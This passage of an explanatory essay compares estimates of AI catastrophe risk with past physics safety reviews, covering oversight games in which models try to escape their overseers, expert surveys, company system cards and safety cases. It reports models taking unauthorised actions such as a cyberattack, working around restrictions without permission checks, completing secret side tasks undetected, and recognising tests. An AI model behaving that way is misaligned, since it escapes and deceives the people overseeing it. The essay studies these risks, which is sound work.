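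The model also has to extrapolate to reach a gap of 400 points, because the ratings of the 14 AI systems span only 274. It assumes that the fitted lines continue straight, although the paper's own framework allows skill to level off. It also assumes that success at each step is independent of the others, and that a system that passes one check can be trusted to perform the next. The Houdinis in the experiments were deceptive only because they were instructed to be.

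Some of these choices may exaggerate the danger from AI and others may understate it, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller erred nearly always on the side of predicting ignition, so a reassuring answer was evidence of safety.

The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of a 400-point gap. If overseers and escapees of equal general ability are evenly matched, the definition of the scale alone gives a failure rate of 91 per cent for a gap of 400, 76 per cent for 200 and 99 per cent for 800. Nobody knows how far a superintelligence would exceed its overseers in ability, and developers could partly control the gap by moving in smaller steps.

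Finally, losing one of these games would lead to catastrophe only if other things also went wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50 per cent chance that developers rely on such oversight alone, the same chance that the AI then tries to escape, and the same chance that an escape is permanent. If the oversight fails 90 per cent of the time, the chance of losing control in this way is about 11 per cent.

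Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if people have to win such a contest repeatedly. With a 10 per cent risk of losing each time, the chance of having lost control passes one half at the seventh contest. This assumes that chance decides each contest separately. If the 10 per cent instead reflects doubt about whether the method works at all, the risk does not build up in this way.

Tegmark's demand for a written calculation is more persuasive than his answer. Anyone who reads the paper can see which assumptions matter and test some of them. The strongest model in the study was a version of GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, so researchers could now repeat the games with a wider gap in capability between models and check whether the trends remain linear.

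### What the surveys asked

Most other estimates of AI catastrophe come from asking experts, and AI Impacts has run the largest surveys. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15 per cent replied (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*; AI Impacts, *FAQ*). Among other questions, AI Impacts asked them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

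Two newer studies used chosen experts instead. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of 339 specialists from industry, universities and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). For the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists considered a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. They answered for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and for one where, by 2030, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing the group's.

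| Survey | When | Who answered | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,321 got this wording | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | May to June 2026 | Members of the expert panel | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | Median 0.08% by 2030, 2% by 2100 |
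| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | May to June 2026 | Members of the expert panel | The same | Median 1% by 2030, 10% by 2100 |
| MIT | 2026 | 272 chosen experts | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or comparable harm by 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk |

The last two studies asked about very different events, so their estimates for 2030 can differ by a factor of ten or more without contradicting each other. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, whereas a severe wave of cyberattacks might do $100 billion in damage without killing anyone. The median expert on the Institute's panel gave a 62 per cent chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050. The MIT figures are also means, which a few very high answers can raise. In the 2023 survey, the mean was more than three times the median.

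Combining the panel's forecasts into a single probability requires one more number, the chance that progress will be rapid. If that chance is 1 in 4, and the risk in all other futures is the same as under slow progress, the risk by 2100 is about 4 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this number. In *Introducing LEAP*, it first presented panellists' answers about its progress scenarios as probabilities. It changed that wording after critics objected that the question had asked panellists to predict other people's judgements.

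### What kind of number a median is

Critics of the 2023 survey suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply, but AI Impacts has good evidence that this did not produce the result. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5 per cent. But these respondents had not calculated their answer, and it was the same as everyone else's. Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many experts in machine learning knew little about the central ideas of AI safety.

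The median estimates have also barely changed. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, AI Impacts found a median of 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when it asked specifically about losing control of AI. In 2023 the medians were again 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. If researchers had based their answers on evidence about AI systems, developments between the two surveys would probably have changed them.

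A median of 5 per cent is not an upper bound, because nobody has an argument that the probability of catastrophe cannot exceed 5 per cent, and about half the respondents gave at least that much. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Surveying ten times as many researchers would measure their opinions more precisely, but it would not test the risk itself in the way that drawing more balls from an urn tests what the urn contains.

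The median can also hide deep disagreement. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger discussed their differences. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The midpoint is about 10 per cent, which neither group believed. The choice of respondents matters too. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience that had chosen to attend a public event at Harvard gave a median between 40 and 60 per cent on nearly the same question as the 2023 survey.

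AI Impacts calls the survey answers rough estimates and says some respondents may answer 5 per cent when they mean something far smaller. It still defends asking, because the answers disprove the old claim that nobody who works on AI is worried. The surveys support that modest conclusion well. They also give governments a reason to investigate, even if the exact figure is wrong.

### The Anthropic statements of September 2026

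On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior colleagues who were staying then supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and said he was not speaking for the company, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

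Hubinger's estimate implies a greater risk than the 10 per cent in the 2022 survey, although Nolan describes the two figures as close. The survey question set no deadline and counted disempowerment as well as extinction, while Hubinger was writing about everyone dying within ten years. His estimate is also far above the 2026 panel's. Even with rapid progress, the median panellist put the chance of a tenth of humanity dying at 1 per cent by 2030 and 5 per cent by 2050, and that should be more likely than everyone dying.

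One reason to take Hubinger seriously is that he knows much more about current systems than most survey respondents. But he did not show how he derived his estimate, and other prominent people who have studied the subject for years disagree with him and with each other. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published the same month, lists estimates from 99.99 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, down to "a lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who has given an estimate of 10 to 20 per cent, said that anyone offering such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

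### Evidence that AI researchers lack

Hinton is right that nobody can yet analyze the risk from AI the way LA-602 analyzed the risk of igniting the atmosphere. AI Impacts notes that researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk, and that the theory of intelligence is less well founded than nuclear physics. Bethe could work out how fast hot air radiates because other physicists had already established how electrons behave. No comparable law lets developers predict from a model's training what it will do when it is more capable than they are. Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

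There is no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence either, because nobody has observed superintelligence emerging elsewhere. As the nearest substitute, Freitas-Groff (2023) compared advanced AI with things that resemble it in some way, such as human intelligence, corporations and existing AI systems. The starting probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which comparisons he used and how he combined them.

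Kent found the same difficulty in choosing comparisons for the collider bounds, but physicists could at least argue from nuclear theory that iron was a fair substitute for gold. It is much harder to say whether a corporation is a fair substitute for a superintelligence. Freitas-Groff still concluded that the comparisons give a reason for concern that does not depend on speculation about future machines, and that most of them do not support a probability of disaster above one half.

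The bomb and the colliders also each had a starting date, and a group of physicists could examine the design beforehand. But many companies in several countries repeatedly decide whether to train, release or connect AI systems, so no single assessment could cover all their decisions.

The risk from AI itself can also change, unlike the cross section of nitrogen, because it depends on how developers build a system and what people let it do. An estimate may go out of date within months, and a frightening one may lead people to reduce the risk. Some forecasters in the 2026 panel gave low figures because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity.

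That expectation points to an advantage AI researchers have over the physicists. AI systems can fail in ways that people survive and study, whereas the atmosphere could not have ignited on a small scale. Nolan reports that models being tested at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Such incidents provide direct evidence of a kind nobody had about strangelets. It is uncertain how much they reveal about far more capable systems. The planners of Castle Bravo also had data from smaller explosions, but they mispredicted the fallout when they scaled the data up.

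### Judging one's own work in a race

In other ways AI closely resembles the earlier cases. The people who know most about the danger are building the technology, and everyone on Earth would share the consequences. Compton said he built the bomb because he feared Nazi rule. Marks says AI companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, adds that many researchers believe that only a superintelligence can secure humanity's long-term survival and that whoever builds the first one could stop everyone else. For researchers who hold that view, a high estimate of the danger is a reason to build one faster.

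The companies' actions show the pressure. After the incidents with their models, Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to pause training while they investigated. Yet OpenAI told reporters on 8 September that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

Unlike the physicists, Hubinger and Marks say the danger is large, and their company goes ahead anyway. Their statements are therefore not go-ahead assessments, and the suspicion that reviewers with a stake in a project will understate its risk does not apply to them directly. Some critics suspect the opposite, that AI researchers exaggerate the danger to raise share prices or win regulation that suits them. Goedecke replies that Yudkowsky has published such warnings since at least 2008, long before there were any shares to promote. This is a good argument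 that the fear is sincere, though it doesn't show that the fear is correct.

If Hubinger is right, the expected deaths exceed 800 million, and the risk is more than 30,000 times the limit attributed to Compton. Few people have said what risk from AI they would accept. AI Impacts found one prominent example, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that his limit "might be as high as" 2 per cent if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. That is higher than any limit the physicists discussed, but below Hubinger's estimate.

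### Did the earlier fears prove groundless?

Sceptics point out that the atmosphere did not ignite and the colliders did not destroy the Earth, so warnings about AI may not come true either. Goedecke himself finds the idea of extinction by AI "too silly to credit", and says he would trust a strong intuition over a convincing-sounding argument. Bethe's similar reaction to Teller's question turned out to be right.

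But Bethe also did the calculation. *On AI Doom*, an essay that checks this argument against the record, points out that the Manhattan Project's scientists mostly stopped worrying because they calculated that ignition would not happen. This history shows that some frightening ideas fail under close expert examination, but not that an idea is safe to dismiss before anyone has managed to examine it that closely. The theory needed for such an examination of AI risk does not exist.

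The record is also very short. Suppose Trinity, the Bevalac, RHIC and the LHC were four independent trials of experiments that physicists judged safe. If each had carried a 50 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of surviving all four would have been 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent. Four successes therefore cannot rule out even a 50 per cent risk at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

Even this overstates what the record can show, because only survivors can compile such a list, which makes the cases a selected sample. A 50 per cent risk at Trinity is absurd because of the physics of nitrogen, not because people survived the test, and that physics has no bearing on AI.

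Early genetic engineering may be a closer precedent for AI, because experts could not calculate its risk. In the early 1970s, the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues who feared that the altered bacteria might escape persuaded him to stop. According to AI Impacts, a committee led by Berg asked in 1974 for a halt to certain experiments of this type, and biologists complied although they disagreed about the danger. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California allowed most of the work to resume under strict rules. Regulators relaxed the rules as experience showed that the work was mostly safe.

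Berg said in 2007 that the biologists had overestimated the risks, but that with no data to go on "it was sensible to choose the prudent approach". This was another groundless fear, as sceptics could point out, but the biologists learned that by working up from safer experiments while the riskiest ones were forbidden. They had also stopped their experiments at the outset, whereas the letter that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026 called for tools to slow the automated development of AI.

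## Safety reports issued when AI models are released

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not fully negligible". Evan Hubinger, an internal reviewer of the report, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. The two judgements are compatible because the report covered models in use in the summer of 2025, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten more years of development.

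AI companies now issue a system card with each important release, describing how they tested the model and what dangers they considered. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every few months on all its models together. Both are go-ahead assessments, since the company uses them to justify releasing a model or continuing to use it. The physicists mostly argued that a disaster could not happen at all, whereas AI companies increasingly accept that their models have dangerous abilities and argue that safeguards contain them. That argument holds only while the safeguards work, but the physicists could rely on facts that nobody has to maintain, such as the properties of nitrogen.

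### What the companies concluded

Anthropic releases its strongest model as Claude Fable, for the public, and Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is available only to organisations Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, dated 1 September, considers four routes to catastrophe. The model might help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, or replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It might take harmful actions of its own where people rely on it heavily. It might also speed up research, including AI research, so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries.

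Anthropic called the risk from known weapons "low, but still not negligible" and judged that the model could not yet replace the rare experts. It rated the risk from automated research as low. It had recently raised its rating for the model's own harmful actions from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. The summary of these findings contains no probabilities. Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the rating for the model's own harmful actions is still "low".

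That rating covers actions that would "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds" of a later catastrophe, rather than the catastrophe itself, so a model that secretly made its successors less safe would presumably count even if nobody died for years. The word "low" is also hard to interpret without a number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change attaches ranges to its verbal ratings, and its "very unlikely" covers anything up to 10 per cent. In June Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which had given the risk from the model's own actions as "low" instead of "very low", but readers could not tell from the words how large the correction was.

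Most of the evidence comes from tests. For version 5.1, specialists in biological and chemical defence tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated its contribution from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, and nobody gave it a 4. In a defensive exercise, teams of biologists used the model to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and a team without one got the highest score for innovation. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the model had largely closed the expertise gap in this exercise. It still concluded that the model could not replace rare experts, because it had few original ideas and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

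Both conclusions may be right, but no rule determines the verdict from the scores. Mowshowitz writes that such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. He also complains that Anthropic has not said what score would have crossed the threshold for new weapons.

One of Anthropic's thresholds is numerical. The company treats automated research as a serious danger if AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated just before the release of version 5.2 that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps by as much as 3. He therefore disputes the finding that the model is below the threshold. Research can speed up without progress speeding up equally, so METR and Anthropic may not be measuring the same thing.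 If they are, the best estimate is only 5 per cent below the threshold, and the range of error extends far above it. The safety factor of 1.6 for igniting the air was more reassuring, because the inputs to that calculation had been chosen to exaggerate the danger.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it released the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The card assigns capability levels instead of rating the risk. OpenAI put both models at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity and its "High" level for biology and chemistry, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released at the "High" level for AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for an earlier model, a model at the Critical level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how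 to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

These levels describe what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause a disaster. OpenAI's case for release therefore also depends on its safeguards being good enough. It called them its strongest yet, but they could be stronger than its earlier safeguards and still be too weak for the danger.

Google DeepMind came closer to estimating harm in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, a predecessor of its current Gemini 4. Its staff used published research, case studies, surveys of experts and their own judgement to identify ways the model might help someone cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They called their estimates "highly uncertain", because there is so little historical data, and used them mainly to decide which scenarios to study first. That is a sensible use of weak estimates, because a ranking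 of scenarios can be right even if every estimate is ten times too high.

### How a safety case is built

Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. A safety case starts with a claim about a stated use, such as "releasing this model to the public does not pose an unacceptable risk". The author divides this claim into smaller ones that would together establish it, and keeps dividing until each can rest on a test result, a measurement or an expert's judgement. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or might not follow from the evidence. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, Google DeepMind requires an internal body to approve a safety case before any broad release.

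Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, distinguish four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. The first three appear in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Its section on harmful actions by the models themselves rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly (an argument from inability), that serious hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that if it exists, people are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it.

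Anthropic gives four reasons for its claim about hidden misalignment, each weaker than the conclusion. It argues that such misalignment is unlikely given its experience with earlier models, somewhat unlikely given experiments with deliberately harmful training, somewhat unlikely given how it trained these models, and unlikely given its test results. Weak reasons can together support a strong conclusion if they are independent, as the RHIC reviewers hoped their arguments about strangelets were. But the first and last reasons may not be independent, because a model that had learned to hide its aims could have produced both the good experience with earlier versions and the good test results.

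Claim 7, that "threat modeling is sufficient", is about the analysis rather than the models. It means that Anthropic has not overlooked an important way for the models to do harm, which no test can establish. Percy Bridgman made the same objection about bombs and the sea in 1946.

Small doubts about individual claims can add up. If a conclusion needs eight independent claims to be true and the author is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all eight are true is 0.95⁸, or 66 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is 92 per cent. Some of Anthropic's claims are fallbacks for others, so the whole argument doesn't necessarily fail if one of them is false, but readers need to know which claims matter most.

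In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify such doubts, using a safety case for the claim that a model could not help much with cyberattacks. They found it difficult to give a meaningful figure for their confidence, but the attempt improved the argument by showing where it was weak. They also proposed using a panel of language models in the role of experts, with the models revising their estimates in rounds, so that other people could repeat the procedure. Repeating it would show whether the estimates are consistent, but consistent estimates can still be wrong, especially if the models were trained on much the same text.

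### A hypothetical report that claims one in a million

Suppose a company reports a 1 in a million chance that releasing a model will lead to a catastrophe that kills a million people. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 20 chance that its argument is unsound, and that an unsound argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The formula that Ord and colleagues applied to the LHC then gives

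P(X) = 10⁻⁶ × 0.95 + 10⁻³ × 0.05 ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 20,000. The expected deaths rise from 1 to 51, and 98 per cent of the risk comes from the second term, the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the company did enough extra testing to lower its own figure to 1 in 10 million, the total would fall by less than 2 per cent. Reducing the chance of an unsound argument from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100 would cut it to about 1 in 90,000.

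These numbers are invented, but an error rate of several per cent is plausible for such a new kind of document. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The gap had gone unnoticed for eleven months. More analysis of the model would not have revealed this mistake, because it was in an assumption about the safeguards.

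No known catastrophe resulted from the gap, so an unsound argument does not by itself make disaster likely. Someone would also have had to notice the weakness, want to cause mass casualties and do everything the model could not do for them. But one case without a known catastrophe is weak evidence about how often such gaps are harmless.

An error can also spread from one document to the next. In its system cards, Anthropic mainly considers how a new model changes the assessment in the latest risk report. This saves work and makes sense if the report is sound. But if the report is flawed, every card that builds on it has the same flaw, so three such cards are not three independent arguments.

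### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a nitrogen nucleus, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Developers often put a model in an invented situation, such as a workplace where it could finish its task by breaking a rule, and see what it does. The situation may look artificial, and the model has probably learned from text that describes similar tests. If it behaves well only because it has recognised the test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave for customers.

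OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of being aware of tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In the predecessor's card, OpenAI (2026) had warned that this awareness limited what the test results could show. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6 Astra was often aware of tests without saying so, and he expects future Astra models always to be aware of them unless OpenAI changes course. "Always" goes beyond the evidence, but a developer who counts only the cases in which a model mentions a test will miss those in which it is aware and doesn't say so, so a low count is not very reassuring.

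The effect on a safety argument can be large. Suppose a developer starts with a 1 in 10 chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and that the tests would expose nine out of ten such models without ever accusing a harmless one. If the model passes, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1 per cent.

Now suppose that models with such a tendency usually recognise the tests, so that only one in ten shows it during testing. The same clean result then lowers the chance only to 9.1 per cent, although the developer sees the same test scores in both cases.

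Cosmic-ray collisions on the Moon were evidence about RHIC only if they resembled RHIC's collisions in the ways that mattered. Similarly, a safety test is evidence about ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Physicists could examine the differences in speed and composition directly, but an AI developer has to guess which differences between the test and ordinary use the model detected.

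Developers can reduce this problem by making tests more realistic, looking for signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity, and monitoring what it does in ordinary work. Anthropic found that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the Mythos 5.1 responses it monitored inside the company involved working around restrictions or launching helper programs without the usual permission checks, and that the model did this to finish users' tasks, not to pursue goals of its own. It found no long-running deception. This is better evidence than a staged test provides because the work was real, but it limits how common deception could be only if the monitoring can recognise deception when it occurs. Anthropic also reported that the model was unusually good at completing secret side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that it might be harder to monitor.

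### Small tests and staged releases

In other respects AI is much easier to test than a bomb. Physicists could not ignite a small part of the atmosphere to see whether the fire would go out. An AI company can train a smaller model first, test the full model in a closed system, and give it to a few outsiders, watching for problems before releasing it to everyone. For example, OpenAI worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, to test a model before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every such request. Every version with the full set of safeguards had refused them, so only one layer had failed, and OpenAI fixed it before the public release.

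Companies can also limit who gets a model. Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, because its abilities had increased so much. It instead gave the model to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. OpenAI at first planned to offer GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a group of testers. If something goes wrong, the company can withdraw access, whereas the builders of a bomb cannot reverse an explosion. A company loses this option if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then keep a copy.

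A staged release gives less protection against a danger that begins inside the company. Anthropic's report rates catastrophic harm from a misaligned model as less likely when customers use it than when Anthropic's staff do, presumably because staff give the models more access to important systems. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company does not plan to release an internal model that seems to be more powerful than Mythos. Keeping Model 2 from the public protects against misuse by outsiders, but it does not reduce the risk from use by staff, which Anthropic considers greater.

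Tests on a smaller model may not show what a larger one will do, because abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report. Testing may also do damage itself. The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating happened during cybersecurity evaluations, when the models were supposed to be under control.

### Who reviews the reports

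Outsiders play a larger part in these assessments than they did in the safety reviews of the colliders. METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5.2. The Institute also tested GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the Institute and the firm Apollo Research tested the previous version. When Google launched Gemini 3, it said it had given the Institute early access and obtained assessments from several firms, including Apollo.

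Reviewing the argument for releasing a model is different from testing the model. METR (2026) reviewed part of such an argument, the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. It published two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report, so the exchange worked somewhat like the one between Kent and the RHIC physicists. In April, Anthropic changed its policy to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, request outside reviews of later reports and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust did not request one in August and thinks it should next time. He also finds it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its main list of catastrophes. The August report does include Claude's review of the section on misalignment, which may catch slips and unclear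 reasoning, but Claude is not an independent judge of its own alignment.

Outside testers also have little time. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, gave its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It published a summary on 2 December. The public could read the RHIC and LHC reviews before those machines started, but a system card normally appears on the same day as the model, and sometimes later. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite having promised governments that it would publish such information.

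### Who sets the limit, and who can stop a release

None of these companies' policies sets the kind of acceptable risk limit Kent wanted, a probability agreed on before anyone sees the results. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which is typical, identifies levels of capability at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards, then requires safeguards for models that reach them. Such thresholds are easier to check than a probability, but they don't specify how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. Companies can also change them, as Anthropic did between its February and August reports with its thresholds for automated research and for new chemical and biological weapons. The new thresholds may be better, but Kent wanted to prevent changes like this.

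The law sets no limit on the probability of a catastrophe either. Anthropic names two sets of rules that apply to it, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on their assessments when they release a model. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It gives officials no power to approve or refuse a release.

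The European code, published in 2025, goes further. Companies that sign it agree to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, to leave a safety margin, and not to go ahead if the risk is too high. They must consider mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, and in most cases they must bring in independent evaluators. But each company writes its own criteria and can base them on capabilities. Signing is voluntary, but the law behind the code is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break that law and, as a last resort, make them restrict or withdraw a model.

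The company that develops a model usually decides whether to release it. The clearest exception came from the United States. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card, records that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June 2026, three days after the date on the card, because of a government directive on export controls. Anthropic later restored access, as it announced on its page for *Claude Fable 5.2*. A government can therefore stop a leading model within days, but in this case it acted under export rules, not because officials had found that the risk exceeded a limit.

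### The commitment to pause

Anthropic's commitments were stricter until February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's old Responsible Scaling Policy listed levels of capability and the protections needed at each level to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic had committed to pause development if it could not provide those protections. The policy set no numerical limit on risk, but a failed assessment would have had a definite consequence.

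Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. The new policy calls for regular risk reports and moves the company's promises about competitors to an appendix, where Anthropic says it would delay development if it had a clear lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

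The company's argument is reasonable for a single developer, but it has a weakness when every developer can use it. Suppose five companies sell models that are equally useful to a terrorist, and together they create a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. If one withdraws, the terrorist uses another, so each company can truthfully report that its model adds almost nothing to the risk. Yet the 1 per cent risk would disappear if all five withdrew. Anthropic's August report covers both the total risk from its models and how much they add to the risk others create, and Mowshowitz approves of this. Readers need the total to judge whether the industry as a whole should go ahead.

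On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers cited the February decision as one of their grounds. The signers included Max Tegmark, Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

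Anthropic can consistently warn about the AI race while taking part in it if it is right that its absence would leave the field to less careful developers. But on that reasoning, the company might continue even if it found a high risk, since it could still think its competitors were worse. The decision to withhold Model 2 shows that Anthropic can still refuse a release, though only when it chooses to. By his own account, Arthur Compton set a stricter condition for the atomic bomb, even though the United States was racing Nazi Germany to build it.
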